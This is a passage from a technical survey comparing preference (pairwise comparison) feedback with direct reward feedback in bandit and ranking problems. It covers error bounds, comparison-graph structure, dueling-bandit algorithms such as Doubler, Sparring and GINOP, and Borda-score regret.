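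For larger gaps, the learner should use more intermediate arms, spaced about 2.4 apart. A standard error of 0.1 then takes about 228 comparisons times the square of the gap. At a gap of 10, four steps of 2.5 take about 23,000 comparisons, while direct comparison takes 2.2 million. If the learner has suitable intermediate arms, the number of comparisons therefore grows quadratically with the gap instead of exponentially. A reward learner needs only 329 pulls of each arm, whatever the gap.

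*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with four players whose utilities are 201, 200, 199 and 0. The top two never play each other, but both play the other two. Only their games against the player at 199 help to separate them, because both almost certainly win every game against the player at 0.

The same effect limits how much a learner gains from having many arms. Suppose 1,000 arms are spaced 0.1 apart, and the learner compares every pair once. An arm in the middle has 999 comparisons, but most are with arms far above or below it. Even if the learner knew all the other utilities, the information about this arm's utility would total only about 10, as much as from 40 comparisons with equal arms. Another thousand arms at the ends of the scale would add almost no information. If the learner saw noisy differences in utility instead, the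 original 999 observations would give a total of 333.

The learner would therefore put two neighboring arms in the middle of the ranking in the wrong order about 41% of the time. With noisy differences, it would do so about 10% of the time. If it made the same number of comparisons but only between arms at most ten places apart, the error rate would be about 14%. To choose those pairs, it would need to know roughly where each arm belongs.

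Chen and colleagues derive the best possible accuracy for a full ranking of evenly spaced arms. Let beta be the spacing, q the share of pairs that the learner compares, and L the number of comparisons per compared pair. If the utilities cover a range of at least about 1, the accuracy depends on L × q × beta. When this product is above 1, the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially as the product grows. Below 1, the number falls only as the inverse square root of the product. With one noisy difference per compared pair, the corresponding quantity is K × q × beta^2/sigma^2, where sigma is the standard deviation of the noise. Wider spacing makes each arm easier to tell from its neighbors, but under the Bradley-Terry model it also leaves fewer close opponents. Doubling the spacing therefore halves the number of comparisons needed but cuts the number of noisy differences needed to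 a quarter.

The paper's algorithm first uses some of the comparison results to sort the arms into leagues, which are groups of arms with similar utilities. It then fits utilities to the remaining results between arms in the same or nearby leagues. If two arms are at least two leagues apart, it orders them by league alone. The algorithm achieves the best possible rate if the number of comparisons per pair grows faster than log(K).

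### Estimating every utility

Suppose the learner can make n observations in total across K arms and wants to estimate every arm's utility. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ask how large the minimax error is, meaning the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve over the possible utilities.

With rewards, the answer is exact. Each arm gets n/K pulls, so if the noise has standard deviation sigma_r, the average squared error per arm is

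K sigma_r^2/n.

For comparisons, they use Thurstone's model, where the noise in a comparison has standard deviation sigma_d. The utilities sum to zero and lie between -B and B, for a known B, and the learner compares every pair equally often. For large n, the average squared error per arm is between

0.0008 v × K sigma_d^2/n and (5/v^2) × K sigma_d^2/n,

where v is the value of p(1 - p) for two arms 2B apart, the widest gap allowed. (The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues gives these expressions for the total error of all the arms, which makes it K times too small.)

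They also give bounds for the Bradley-Terry model. Here the error is the squared error in the difference between two compared arms, averaged over the comparisons. It is between

0.001 K s^2/n and 1.37 (e^(B/s) + e^(-B/s))^4 × K s^2/n.

The average error therefore depends on K and n in the same way for rewards and comparisons. Doubling the number of arms doubles the error, and doubling the number of observations halves it. So which kind of data is better depends on the noise levels and B, but not on K or n.

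The bounds are too far apart to show whether comparisons or rewards are better in most practical cases. If B equals sigma_d, the factors in front of K sigma_d^2/n are 0.000018 and 10,100. Comparisons are certain to be better only if the noise in rewards is about 100 times the noise in comparisons, and rewards only if their noise is less than half a percent of the noise in comparisons.

The proofs make both bounds loose. For the lower bound, Shah and colleagues construct a large set of possible utilities that are well separated but produce similar data, so any estimator must sometimes confuse them. This argument gives the right growth with K and n, but its constants are far too small. For the upper bound, they combine the flattest likelihood any pair could have with the largest noise any pair could have, although lopsided pairs, which have a flat likelihood, have little noise. The factor for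 the Bradley-Terry model contains the square of 1/(p(1 - p)) for the widest gap, whereas the Fisher information of a comparison suggests the first power. At a gap of 3, the square is 490 and the first power is 22.

When the arms are nearly equal, we can calculate the large-sample error from the Fisher information. In Thurstone's model with many arms, the factor is pi/4, or 0.79. Comparisons then give the smaller error if sigma_d is less than 1.13 times sigma_r. If the judge's impression of each arm is as noisy as a reward, sigma_d is 1.41 times sigma_r, and rewards give the smaller error. People's comparisons may be less noisy than that, as the same researchers found in several crowdsourcing tasks.

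The upper bounds grow without limit as B increases, and Shah and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the learner makes ten comparisons, the better arm wins all of them with probability at least 1/1,024. The learner must then choose a finite estimate of the utility gap, but the true gap could be arbitrarily larger. The expected squared error is at least 1/1,024 times the square of that shortfall, so it has no upper limit. A larger n makes it less likely that the better arm wins every time, but never impossible. Limiting the utilities solves the problem because the learner can restrict its estimates to the same range. With rewards, the learner needs no such limit because the error does not depend on the size of the utilities.

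The learner could also ask the judge to pick the best of m arms instead of the better of two. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed m, this changes the constants but not how the error scales with K and n. For nearly equal arms under the multi-option version of the Bradley-Terry model, the average squared error is proportional to m/(m - 1). Picking the best of seven therefore takes about 58% as many questions as comparing pairs to reach the same error, and the figure stays above 50% however large m is. The gain may be smaller in practice, since people may choose less reliably from a longer list.

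### How the choice of pairs affects the error

So far the learner has compared every pair equally often. With 1,000 arms that takes at least 499,500 comparisons, so it may be better to compare only some of the pairs. Shah and colleagues relate the error to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often the learner compares each pair.

Consider any pattern of errors e_1 to e_K that sums to zero and whose squares sum to 1. The second eigenvalue is the smallest value that the average of (e_i - e_j)^2 over the comparisons can take. If it is small, there is a pattern of errors that barely affects the differences between compared arms, so the data do little to correct it. The total squared error of the utilities is at most a constant times

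K s^2/(n × second eigenvalue),

where the constant depends on B. When the learner compares all pairs equally often, the eigenvalue is 2/(K - 1), which gives an error of order K^2/n. No other graph has a better order.

The table shows Shah and colleagues' bounds for several graphs, with each pair used compared equally often. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 with 100 nearly equal arms, using the Fisher information of 1/4.

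| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Order of the total squared error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | K^2/n | 19,600 |
| Each arm with six others, chosen at random | 300 | K^2/n | about 25,000 |
| One arm with every other arm | 99 | K^2/n | 38,800 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, and one pair between the groups | 2,451 | K^3/n to K^4/n | 274,000 |
| A chain, each arm with the next | 99 | K^3/n to K^4/n | 660,000 |

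A reward learner that uses sample means needs 16,450 pulls for the same precision when its rewards have Gumbel noise of scale 1. Comparisons are therefore nearly as efficient as rewards per observation if the arms are close and the graph is good. However, rewards also reveal the level of the utilities.

The graph in the second row is an expander, a graph with few edges but no bottleneck. Comparing only the pairs it connects gives estimates almost as precise as comparing all pairs, and the learner can cover those pairs with a few hundred comparisons instead of thousands.

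In the graph with two groups, the single pair between them is a bottleneck. The graph has about K^2/4 pairs, so this one gets about 4n/K^2 comparisons. Each has information of 1/4, so the estimated offset between the groups has a variance of about K^2/n. An error of D in the offset shifts every utility by D/2 and adds K D^2/4 to the total squared error. On average, this is K^3/(4n). (The 2014 paper gives K^3/n as an upper bound, but with an eigenvalue that is too large. With the eigenvalue in the 2015 paper, the upper bound is K^4/n.)

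A learner that can choose how often to compare each pair can largely fix this. If it uses about 6% of its comparisons on the pair between the groups, it needs about 32,000 in total instead of 274,000.

This problem doesn't arise with rewards, because each arm's estimate uses only that arm's rewards, so the total error depends only on how many pulls each arm gets.

The graph affects the error because the learner observes differences between utilities. Even if the judge reports a noisy number for each difference instead of one bit, the minimax error that Shah and colleagues derive is proportional to the sum of the inverses of all the nonzero eigenvalues, so the learner still does badly with a chain or a bottleneck. But this bound holds without any limit on the utilities, so the growth of the error with B comes from seeing only which arm won.

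### Sharper results

The second eigenvalue describes only the worst pattern of errors, so bounds based on it can be too pessimistic. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that when the learner compares each pair in the graph many times, the relative error in the strengths grows with the square root of the graph's resistance. They give an algorithm that achieves this error and prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

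Chen proves a similar result for maximum likelihood that bounds the error in each difference separately. With enough comparisons, the error in the difference between any two arms is at most a factor times the square root of their effective resistance, ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The factor is the square root of the largest odds in any compared pair, which is at most about 4.5 if no compared arms are more than 3 apart. The overall range of the utilities can be much wider without increasing this factor, whereas the bounds of Shah and colleagues depend on the widest gap between any two arms, even if the learner never compares them.

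Close arms make informative comparisons, but a learner that compares only close arms has to link distant ones through long chains. Chen studies K arms in a row, where the learner compares each arm with all those at most r places away. If r is at least of the order of sqrt(K), the learner can estimate the difference between the two ends about as precisely as the difference between neighbors. For 10,000 arms, that means comparing each arm with about a hundred on either side, ignoring constants. If the arms form a square grid, r only needs to be of the order of sqrt(log K). The proof for maximum likelihood requires many comparisons, so Chen also gives a method that works with far fewer. It fits smaller parts of the graph separately and then joins them.

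The standard errors in this section assume that the estimates are approximately normal. Classical theory guarantees this when the number of arms is fixed, but not when it grows with the data. Fang and colleagues review newer results that cover the second case. If the learner picks pairs at random, the approximation holds even when the number of opponents per arm grows only as a power of log(K). For uneven comparison graphs, existing results usually require that no arm has far fewer opponents than the others.

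Pukdee and colleagues extend the second eigenvalue to utilities computed from features, for example by a neural network. For two candidate utility functions, they divide the functions' average squared disagreement about the utility differences between compared responses by the variance of their disagreement over all responses. They define connectivity as the smallest value of this ratio across all pairs of candidates. If connectivity is low, two quite different utility functions can give almost the same predictions for the compared responses.

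The researchers tested the measure on artificial data with 16 items, using a small neural network to set the true utilities. They varied how they drew the losing responses. When these were nearly always among the best or nearly always among the worst, connectivity was low and the fitted utilities ordered fewer pairs correctly. However, high connectivity did not guarantee a good ordering. In another test, they multiplied all the true utilities by a constant. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity improved the ordering when the constant was large, but not when it was small, because the gaps between the items were then too small for the learner to order them with the available data.

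## Does preference feedback make the best arm harder to find?

A learner that only has to play the better arm doesn't need a precise measurement of the utility gap. Measuring a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons, but the better arm wins more than 99% of the time, so a handful of comparisons is enough to identify it. The difficult choices are between nearly equal arms, where a comparison keeps about three quarters of the information in the difference between two noisy rewards. Preference feedback therefore makes the best arm only a little harder to find if the learner can tell the leading arms apart by comparing them with each other, but much harder if it has to compare them with poor arms to do so.

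### Seeing differences without seeing gains

Partial monitoring is a general theory of repeated decisions in which the learner may not see what it earns. In each round, the environment picks a hidden outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner knows the gain and the feedback symbol for each pair of action and outcome, but it sees only the symbol. For example, a shop that posts a price sees whether the customer buys, but not the highest price the customer would have paid.

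Gajane and Urvoy describe the dueling bandit in these terms. In each round, the outcome is a list of the K arms' gains, each 0 or 1, and the action is a pair of arms, possibly the same arm twice. The learner earns the average of the pair's gains and sees a win, a tie or a loss. With four arms, there are 16 possible outcomes and 10 possible actions.

The theory sorts games into four classes according to how regret must grow with the number of rounds, T:

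| Class | What the feedback reveals | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Irrelevant, because one action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | Every difference in gain between neighboring actions is locally observable | about sqrt(T) |
| Hard | The differences are observable, but some of them not locally | about T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Some difference between two potentially best actions is not observable | proportional to T |

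The difference in gain between two actions is observable if some weighted sum of feedback indicators equals it for every outcome. Each indicator is 1 if a particular action produces a particular symbol, and 0 otherwise. Two actions are neighbors if a small change in outcome frequencies can switch the best choice directly from one to the other. Their difference is locally observable if such a sum needs feedback only from those two actions and from others that are equally good at the switching point. In an easy game, a learner can therefore compare two leading actions by playing actions that are nearly as good as either.

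In the dueling bandit, the potentially best actions are those that play one arm twice. Playing arm i twice and playing arm j twice are equally good when the two arms tie for the lead. At that point, comparing i with j is just as good, and its feedback reveals the difference. If m_i and m_j are the gains of the round, then

m_i - m_j = (1 if i wins, otherwise 0) - (1 if j wins, otherwise 0).

This holds because, with gains of 0 and 1, a winner always leads by exactly 1.

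The proof extends this to every other pair of actions. If two actions share arm k, its gain cancels:

(m_i + m_k)/2 - (m_k + m_j)/2 = (m_i - m_j)/2.

If two pairs share no arm, the learner can change one arm at a time and add the two differences. The game is therefore easy, with regret of order sqrt(T) up to logarithmic factors, as in a bandit problem with rewards. The learner never finds out the gains themselves, because every comparison is a tie whether all the gains are zero or all are one.

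General partial-monitoring algorithms do not use all of this structure. They treat each pair of arms as a separate action, and the best guarantee Gajane and Urvoy find for them is of order K sqrt(T). REX3, an algorithm built for dueling bandits, achieves order sqrt(KT), which is ten times smaller with a hundred arms.

The proof depends on the gains being 0 or 1. Suppose gains can also be 0.4 or 0.5, and the judge still reports only which gain is larger. In one round, arm i has a gain of 0.5 and every other arm has a gain of 0.4. In another, arm i has a gain of 1 and the others still have 0.4. Every possible comparison has the same result in both rounds, but arm i leads by 0.1 in the first and by 0.6 in the second. No weighted sum of the feedback can equal both leads, so this game is hopeless. The same problem arises with arms X and Y in the earlier example, where the arm with the lower mean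 wins most comparisons.

### Running a reward algorithm on wins and losses

Doubler, the algorithm with which Ailon and colleagues reduce dueling bandits to ordinary ones under the linear link, works in epochs of 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds:

1. Start with a list of opponents that contains one arbitrary arm.
2. Reset the ordinary algorithm, for example UCB.
3. In each round of the epoch, draw the left arm at random from the list and let the algorithm choose the right arm. Give the algorithm a reward of 1 if the right arm wins and 0 if it loses.
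4. At the end of the epoch, replace the list with all the arms played on the right, including repeats. Return to step 2 for an epoch twice as long.

Because the list stays fixed during an epoch, the algorithm is solving an ordinary bandit problem in which the best arm has the highest average reward. Let B(n) be a bound on the algorithm's regret after n rounds. The gaps between average rewards are half the gaps in utility, and average regret also counts only half of each arm's shortfall. The right arms of an epoch with n rounds therefore add at most B(n) to the learner's regret. The next epoch has twice as many left arms, drawn at random from these right arms, so they add at most 2B(n).

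Doubler's total regret is thus at most about three times the sum of B(n) over the epochs. If B(n) grows like sqrt(n), the last few epochs dominate the sum, and Doubler's regret has the same order as the ordinary algorithm's. If B(n) grows like log(n), the epochs contribute more evenly. The number of epochs grows like log(T) (twenty epochs cover about two million rounds), so the sum has an extra factor of log(T). With UCB, Doubler's regret is of order H log(T)^2, where H is the sum of 1/gap over the arms below the best, compared with H log(T) for UCB with rewards.

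MultiSBM, another of their algorithms, removes the extra logarithm when the number of arms is finite. It runs K copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each arm. The right arm of one round becomes the left arm of the next, and that arm's copy chooses the new right arm. The left arm is therefore always the same for any given copy. The total regret is less than K times that of a single copy because MultiSBM seldom uses the copies that belong to poor arms. As the copies learn, the best arm appears on the left increasingly often, so its copy is eventually used in most rounds.

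For large T, MultiSBM's regret matches UCB's, including its dependence on the gaps. But T may need to be very large, because the bound multiplies H by the sum of log(T) and slower-growing terms such as K log(K). With 100 arms and a million rounds, log(T) is about 14 and K log(K) is about 461.

Ailon and colleagues also point out that a learner that observes rewards can use a dueling algorithm. For each duel, the learner pulls both arms, observes rewards u and v, and declares the first arm the winner with probability (1 + u - v)/2. The learner's regret is at most twice that of the dueling algorithm, so comparisons can't reduce regret below half of what is unavoidable with rewards.

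Their simplest method, Sparring, has one bandit algorithm choose the left arm and another choose the right arm, and rewards whichever wins. It had the lowest regret in all their experiments, which used six arms and up to 32,000 rounds. They could not prove a regret bound for it, because each algorithm's rewards depend on what the other is learning.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, prove one for a closely related method by choosing bandit algorithms that tolerate changing rewards. Suppose the two algorithms show arms a and b. Exactly one arm loses, so their losses add up to 1. If each algorithm had instead played a fixed arm k against the same opponent, their expected losses would have added up to p_ak + p_bk. The difference is

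1 - p_ak - p_bk = (p_ka - 1/2) + (p_kb - 1/2),

which is twice the round's regret against arm k, measured in win probability. The learner's expected regret is therefore exactly the average of the two algorithms' regrets.

With the chosen algorithm, the expected regret is at most 4 sqrt(KT) + 1, even if the win probabilities change arbitrarily from round to round. If the probabilities are fixed and one arm beats all the others, the regret is of order log(T) times the sum of 1/margin over the other arms, where an arm's margin is the best arm's probability of beating it minus one half. This second bound matches the known lower bound up to a constant and requires neither utilities nor a link.

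### The best arm against itself

Unlike a reward learner, a preference learner gets no information from playing only the best arm, because comparing that arm with itself gives a coin flip. This disadvantage has only a modest effect on total regret.

Suppose a learner wants to check an arm whose utility is a small amount D below the best. A preference learner compares it with the best arm, which adds D/2 to its average regret and gives Fisher information of about 1/4 on the gap. A reward learner that already knows the best arm's mean pulls only the arm being checked, which adds D to its regret. If the noise is Gumbel with scale 1 and the learner uses sample means, each pull gives information of 0.61. Comparisons therefore give information of 0.5/D per unit of regret, and rewards give 0.61/D. An estimator designed for Gumbel noise would raise the figure for rewards to 1/D.

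The preference learner incurs regret in every informative round, but only half as much per round, because the other arm it shows is the best one. Information per unit of regret depends on D in the same way for both learners.

### The worst-case curvature constant

The guarantees so far are for a linear link or for regret measured in win probability. If the learner has to convert win probabilities into utilities, a logistic link creates another difficulty, because a tiny error in the win probability becomes a large error in the utility difference when the arms are very unequal. The link's slope is p(1 - p) when s = 1, so it falls from 1/4 for equal arms to nearly zero for very unequal ones.

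The preference-to-reward interface of Wang and colleagues supplies estimated rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. It asks the judge for comparisons between a new trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory only if these functions disagree about the difference in reward between the two. It then discards the functions that no longer fit.

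The algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of the order of

d^2 / (a^2 × e^2),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here e is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and a is the smallest slope of the link. The eluder dimension d measures, roughly, how many times a function can still surprise a learner that has seen its earlier values. About d trajectories trigger questions to the judge, and each takes a number of comparisons proportional to d/(a^2 × e^2). The total does not grow with the number of trajectories, which is a clear advantage over asking about every one.

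The difficulty comes from the small slope of the logistic link. If total rewards range from 0 to 10, the smallest slope, a, is about 1/22,000, so 1/a^2 is about 485 million. The interface also compares every trajectory with one from a random policy. Good trajectories are likely to be far better than this reference, and the link is flattest when the two rewards are far apart.

The worst-case curvature constant, kappa, is the inverse of the smallest slope over all pairs of arms. If utilities range from -S to S, the widest gap is 2S, and

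kappa = e^(2S) + 2 + e^(-2S).

| S | Widest gap | kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,028 |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite three algorithms from 2021 to 2024 for utilities that are a weighted sum of d features. All three have regret bounds of order kappa × d × sqrt(T) over T rounds. With S = 5 and ten features, regret can be at most 10 per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, such a bound falls below that maximum only after about 485 million rounds.

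A more reliable judge makes the best arm easier to find, but it also makes these bounds larger. If the noise scale falls from 1 to 0.5, C beats B in 98% of comparisons instead of 88%, yet kappa for arms A, B and C rises from 22 to 203, so the bound becomes nine times as large. The factor of kappa appears because the bounds apply the smallest slope to every comparison, including those between similar arms.

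With a limited number of separate arms, a learner can avoid the exponential factor. Saha and Gaillard's bound on win-probability regret doesn't require a link function. Under the Bradley-Terry model with gaps of at most 10, an arm's shortfall in utility is at most about 20 times its shortfall in win probability, since the ratio peaks at the widest gap, at 10/0.49995. The expected utility regret is therefore at most about 20 × (4 sqrt(KT) + 1), with a factor of 20 instead of 22,000. But this bound grows with the number of arms, so it doesn't help a learner that chooses among millions of arms described by a few features.

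### Choosing pairs that are both good and informative

For that case, Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an algorithm called GINOP. It assumes that the utilities follow an unknown function from a known class, such as weighted sums of features, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, it finds the function f that best fits the answers so far, and keeps every function in the class that fits almost as well. For any two arms x and y, let w(x, y) be the largest disagreement among these functions about the difference in utility between x and y. GINOP plays the pair with the highest value of

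f(x) + f(y) + w(x, y).

The first two terms favor arms that seem good, and the third favors pairs whose difference is uncertain. Since w(x, x) = 0, an arm gets no bonus for being paired with itself. The overall level of the utilities can't be identified, but it doesn't affect which pair scores highest, because raising every estimate by the same amount raises every pair's score equally.

Suppose the estimated utilities of A, B and C are 0, 2.8 and 3, and the uncertainty is 0.6 for B against C and 1.5 for A against either. The pair B and C scores 6.4, C with itself scores 6, and A with C scores 4.5. GINOP compares B with C, even though comparisons with A are more uncertain, because A is very unlikely to be the best arm. If the uncertainty for B against C falls below 0.2, GINOP plays C against itself.

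The rule guarantees that the average regret of a round is at most w(x, y) for the pair it plays, as long as the true function is among those it has kept. The best arm's true lead over x is at most its estimated lead plus the uncertainty:

mu_best - mu_x ≤ f(best) - f(x) + w(best, x).

GINOP chose x and y over the pair of x and the best arm, so f(best) + w(best, x) is at most f(y) + w(x, y). Therefore

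mu_best - mu_x ≤ f(y) - f(x) + w(x, y).

The same inequality holds with x and y exchanged. Averaging the two cancels the estimates and leaves w(x, y). When GINOP plays an arm against itself, this uncertainty is zero, so that arm must be the best.

How fast the uncertainty shrinks depends on the slope of the link at the pairs the learner plays. If the two arms in a round have an average regret of r, their utilities differ by at most 2r, because neither arm is better than the best arm. With an average regret of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2 and the slope is at least 0.247, almost the maximum. The slope can be small only in rounds with high regret, and a learner that plays well has few of those.

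Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. Apart from constants and logarithms, GINOP's regret after T rounds is at most

sqrt(4 × T × D × log(N)) + kappa × D^2 × log(N).

N measures the size of the function class. The 4 is the inverse of the slope when the best arm meets itself. D is a new version of the eluder dimension that weights squared errors in a utility difference by the slope at that pair, so an error that barely changes the win probability counts for little. When utilities are weighted sums of d features, D and log(N) are both proportional to d, and the bound becomes

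2d sqrt(T) + kappa × d^3.

Kappa no longer multiplies the term that grows with sqrt(T). That term's order, d sqrt(T), matches a known lower bound for comparisons and the corresponding guarantee for rewards. MultiSBM had already shown a similar pattern in 2014. Ailon and colleagues extended MultiSBM to some curved links, and the curvature constant multiplies only the slower-growing terms in its bound.

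The improvement is large, but kappa still matters for a long time. With S = 5 and ten features, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Rounds | Largest possible regret | Earlier bound | GINOP's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 220 million | 22 million |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 22 million |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 22 billion | 24 million |
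| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 220 billion | 42 million |

The kappa term is the larger part of GINOP's bound until about 1.2 trillion rounds, or about 227,000 rounds if S = 1.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP for 2,000 rounds with 30 arms and averaged the regret over 20 trials. The utility functions were a weighted sum of ten features, a standard optimization test function, and a cosine function learned with a neural network. GINOP had lower regret than seven of the eight earlier preference-based algorithms and about the same regret as the eighth, MR-LPF, which also avoids the dependence on kappa. The other seven explore too much because they use kappa to decide how much to explore.

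The experiments suggest that the selection rule works well in practice long before its guarantee becomes useful. They do not test whether comparisons are as good as rewards, because none of the competing algorithms received rewards.

### What "as efficient as direct rewards" covers

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. This conclusion applies to the leading term of the regret bound, under the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise scale and a function class that contains the true utilities. Regret eventually grows at the same rate with either kind of feedback, but the two learners may still differ in their regret after a given number of rounds and in what they learn about the arms.

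In particular, it does not cover estimating every utility. A good learner soon stops playing A, whether its feedback is preferences or rewards. Suppose a preference learner has compared A with C 20 times. The standard error of the estimated utility difference is about 1.05, and there is a 38% chance that C won every time, which would make the maximum likelihood estimate from those comparisons infinite. A reward learner that has pulled A 20 times can estimate its mean with a standard error of 0.29 if the noise is Gumbel with scale 1. Both learners have enough data to avoid A, but only the reward learner has a useful estimate of A's utility.

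*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) also gives algorithms for rewards and for Bradley-Terry comparisons whose regret bounds have the same order. The result applies to a learner that is penalized for departing from a reference policy, as is common when developers train language models on preferences. Both bounds grow only as a power of log(T), but they grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

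This setting favors comparisons in two ways. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so kappa is at most 5.1. The learner also draws one of the two options from the reference policy, and the regret counts only the other.

In reinforcement learning, replacing per-step rewards with a single total can make learning harder than replacing totals with comparisons does. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends an algorithm that learns from one total reward per trajectory to Bradley-Terry comparisons between trajectories, with equivalent statistical efficiency. It also constructs a two-step problem with d features in which a learner given only the total needs exponentially many trajectories in d. If the learner receives a reward for each step, on the order of d^2 trajectories are enough for a fixed accuracy.

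### When only poor arms can separate the leaders

These guarantees assume that the learner can tell good arms apart by comparing them with each other. An arm's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other arms. If the goal is to find the arm with the highest Borda score, and no utility model restricts the win probabilities, comparing good arms with each other may not be enough to tell them apart.

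Suppose there are two strong arms, G and H, and two weak ones. G and H each win half of their comparisons with each other. G beats each weak arm with probability 0.9, and H does so with probability 0.8. The weak arms are evenly matched. The Borda scores are 0.77 for G, 0.70 for H and 0.27 for each weak arm. However often the learner compares G with H, it can't tell which has the higher score. It has to play the weak arms, even though it knows they are weak. Each time it compares G with a weak arm, the average regret in Borda score is 0.25.

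This could not happen under the Bradley-Terry model. If G and H tied with each other, they would have the same utility and so do equally well against every other arm.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, prove that regret of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) is unavoidable when the win probabilities can be arbitrary and can change from round to round. The power of 2/3 can be explained by considering a learner that explores with poor arms for n rounds and then commits to one arm. Exploration adds regret proportional to n. The learner's score estimates may still be wrong by about 1/sqrt(n), which can add T/sqrt(n) over the remaining rounds. The sum is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and the total regret is then of the same order. Ignoring constants, regret of order T^(2/3) is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for regret of order sqrt(T).

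Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, reaches this rate apart from logarithmic factors. It draws both arms at random using the same probabilities, q. If arm i is on the left and beats arm j, the algorithm credits arm i with 1/(K × q_i × q_j), which is large for pairs that it rarely plays. An arm's expected credit equals its average win probability against all K arms, counting a match against itself as a tie. This requires every arm to keep some minimum chance of appearing as an opponent, so the algorithm never entirely stops playing poor arms.

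Even if the best arm always leads by a fixed margin, this effect increases regret. Saha and colleagues show that if the best arm's average Borda score stays at least Delta above every other arm's, the unavoidable regret is of order K/Delta^2. In an ordinary bandit problem, it is of order K/Delta, ignoring logarithmic factors. With Delta = 0.05, the factor per arm is 400 instead of 20.

The slower rate comes from defining the goal by Borda scores, not from arbitrary preferences. Saha and Gaillard also let win probabilities change arbitrarily, yet their regret is of order sqrt(KT). They measure regret against a fixed arm by how often that arm would have beaten the arms the learner played. In the example, confusing G with H then adds no regret, because the two arms tie. A Borda score also depends on how an arm does against opponents that a good learner would avoid playing.

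*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) finds the slow rate even with a parametric model. For a broad class of models with d features, they prove that Borda regret must grow at least as fast as d^(2/3) × T^(2/3). Their algorithm, which explores first and then commits, nearly matches this bound.

The hard cases in this class cannot be Bradley-Terry models with a moderate kappa. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so with s = 1, two arms' chances of beating any third arm differ by at most a quarter of their utility gap, and their chances of beating each other differ by at most half of it. Their Borda scores therefore differ by at most half the gap, so an algorithm whose utility regret grows like sqrt(T) has Borda regret that grows no faster.

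### How much the Bradley-Terry model saves in ranking

A learner may want to rank the arms without caring how good the arms it plays along the way are. Then only the number of comparisons counts, and assuming the Bradley-Terry model saves less than one might expect. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, rank arms by their Borda scores, which give the same order as the utilities if the model is true. Their algorithm can find the best arm, the top few or the whole ranking:

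1. Compare every arm that does not yet have a place with a randomly chosen opponent.
2. Update each arm's share of wins and a margin of error.
3. Give an arm its place once its share of wins is clearly on one side of the relevant boundary, and stop choosing opponents for it.
4. Repeat until every arm has a place.

The algorithm works for any table of win probabilities in which the scores on either side of each boundary differ. Heckel and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons it needs is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound that holds even when the answers are known to follow a particular link, such as the logistic. If all win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, knowing the link reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. They weigh this small gain against the risk that the model is wrong, which can be serious in their simulations.

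The result concerns how the number of comparisons grows, and the algorithm is conservative. For A, B and C, the Borda scores are 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92. If the observed shares equaled these scores, the algorithm would need about 1,700 comparisons to declare C the best arm with 95% confidence. Counting wins after 20 comparisons per pair, or 60 in total, would almost always put C first.

Prior knowledge can still save many comparisons in two cases. First, if a few features determine the utilities of many arms, the lower bound of Heckel and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes each arm has its own unknown utility. Second, if some win probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, they note that parametric models can bring significant gains. For example, with the earlier 1,000 arms spaced 0.1 apart, a learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model can estimate roughly where each arm belongs and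 then compare it mainly with its neighbors instead of with random opponents.

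## When does a good decision need utility values and not only an order?

A learner that only has to play the best arm needs no more than the order of the arms. With utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, or 0, 2.9 and 3, it should play C. But if the options are uncertain or cost something, or if one choice has to serve several contexts or people, two sets of utilities with the same order can call for opposite decisions:

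| Decision | What the learner needs | Same order, opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Which arm to play | The order | Impossible |
| B for certain, or an even chance of A or C | Ratios of utility differences | The lottery for (0, 1, 3), B for (0, 2.9, 3) |
| Whether any arm is worth a cost of 2 | The level and the unit | C for (0, 1, 3), no arm for (-2, -1, 1) |
| Which of two contexts or people to help | Utility differences in a common unit | See the example of the two contexts below |

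### Lotteries and costs

A learner can rank the arms perfectly and still choose badly between a lottery and a sure arm, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing magnitudes separately, by correlating the true and estimated sizes of the utility differences between pairs of options. If the true utilities of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, estimates of 0, 2.9 and 3 order every pair correctly, but the correlation over the three pairs is only 0.03. Estimates of 5, 7 and 11 give a correlation of 1 because they differ from the true utilities only in level and unit.

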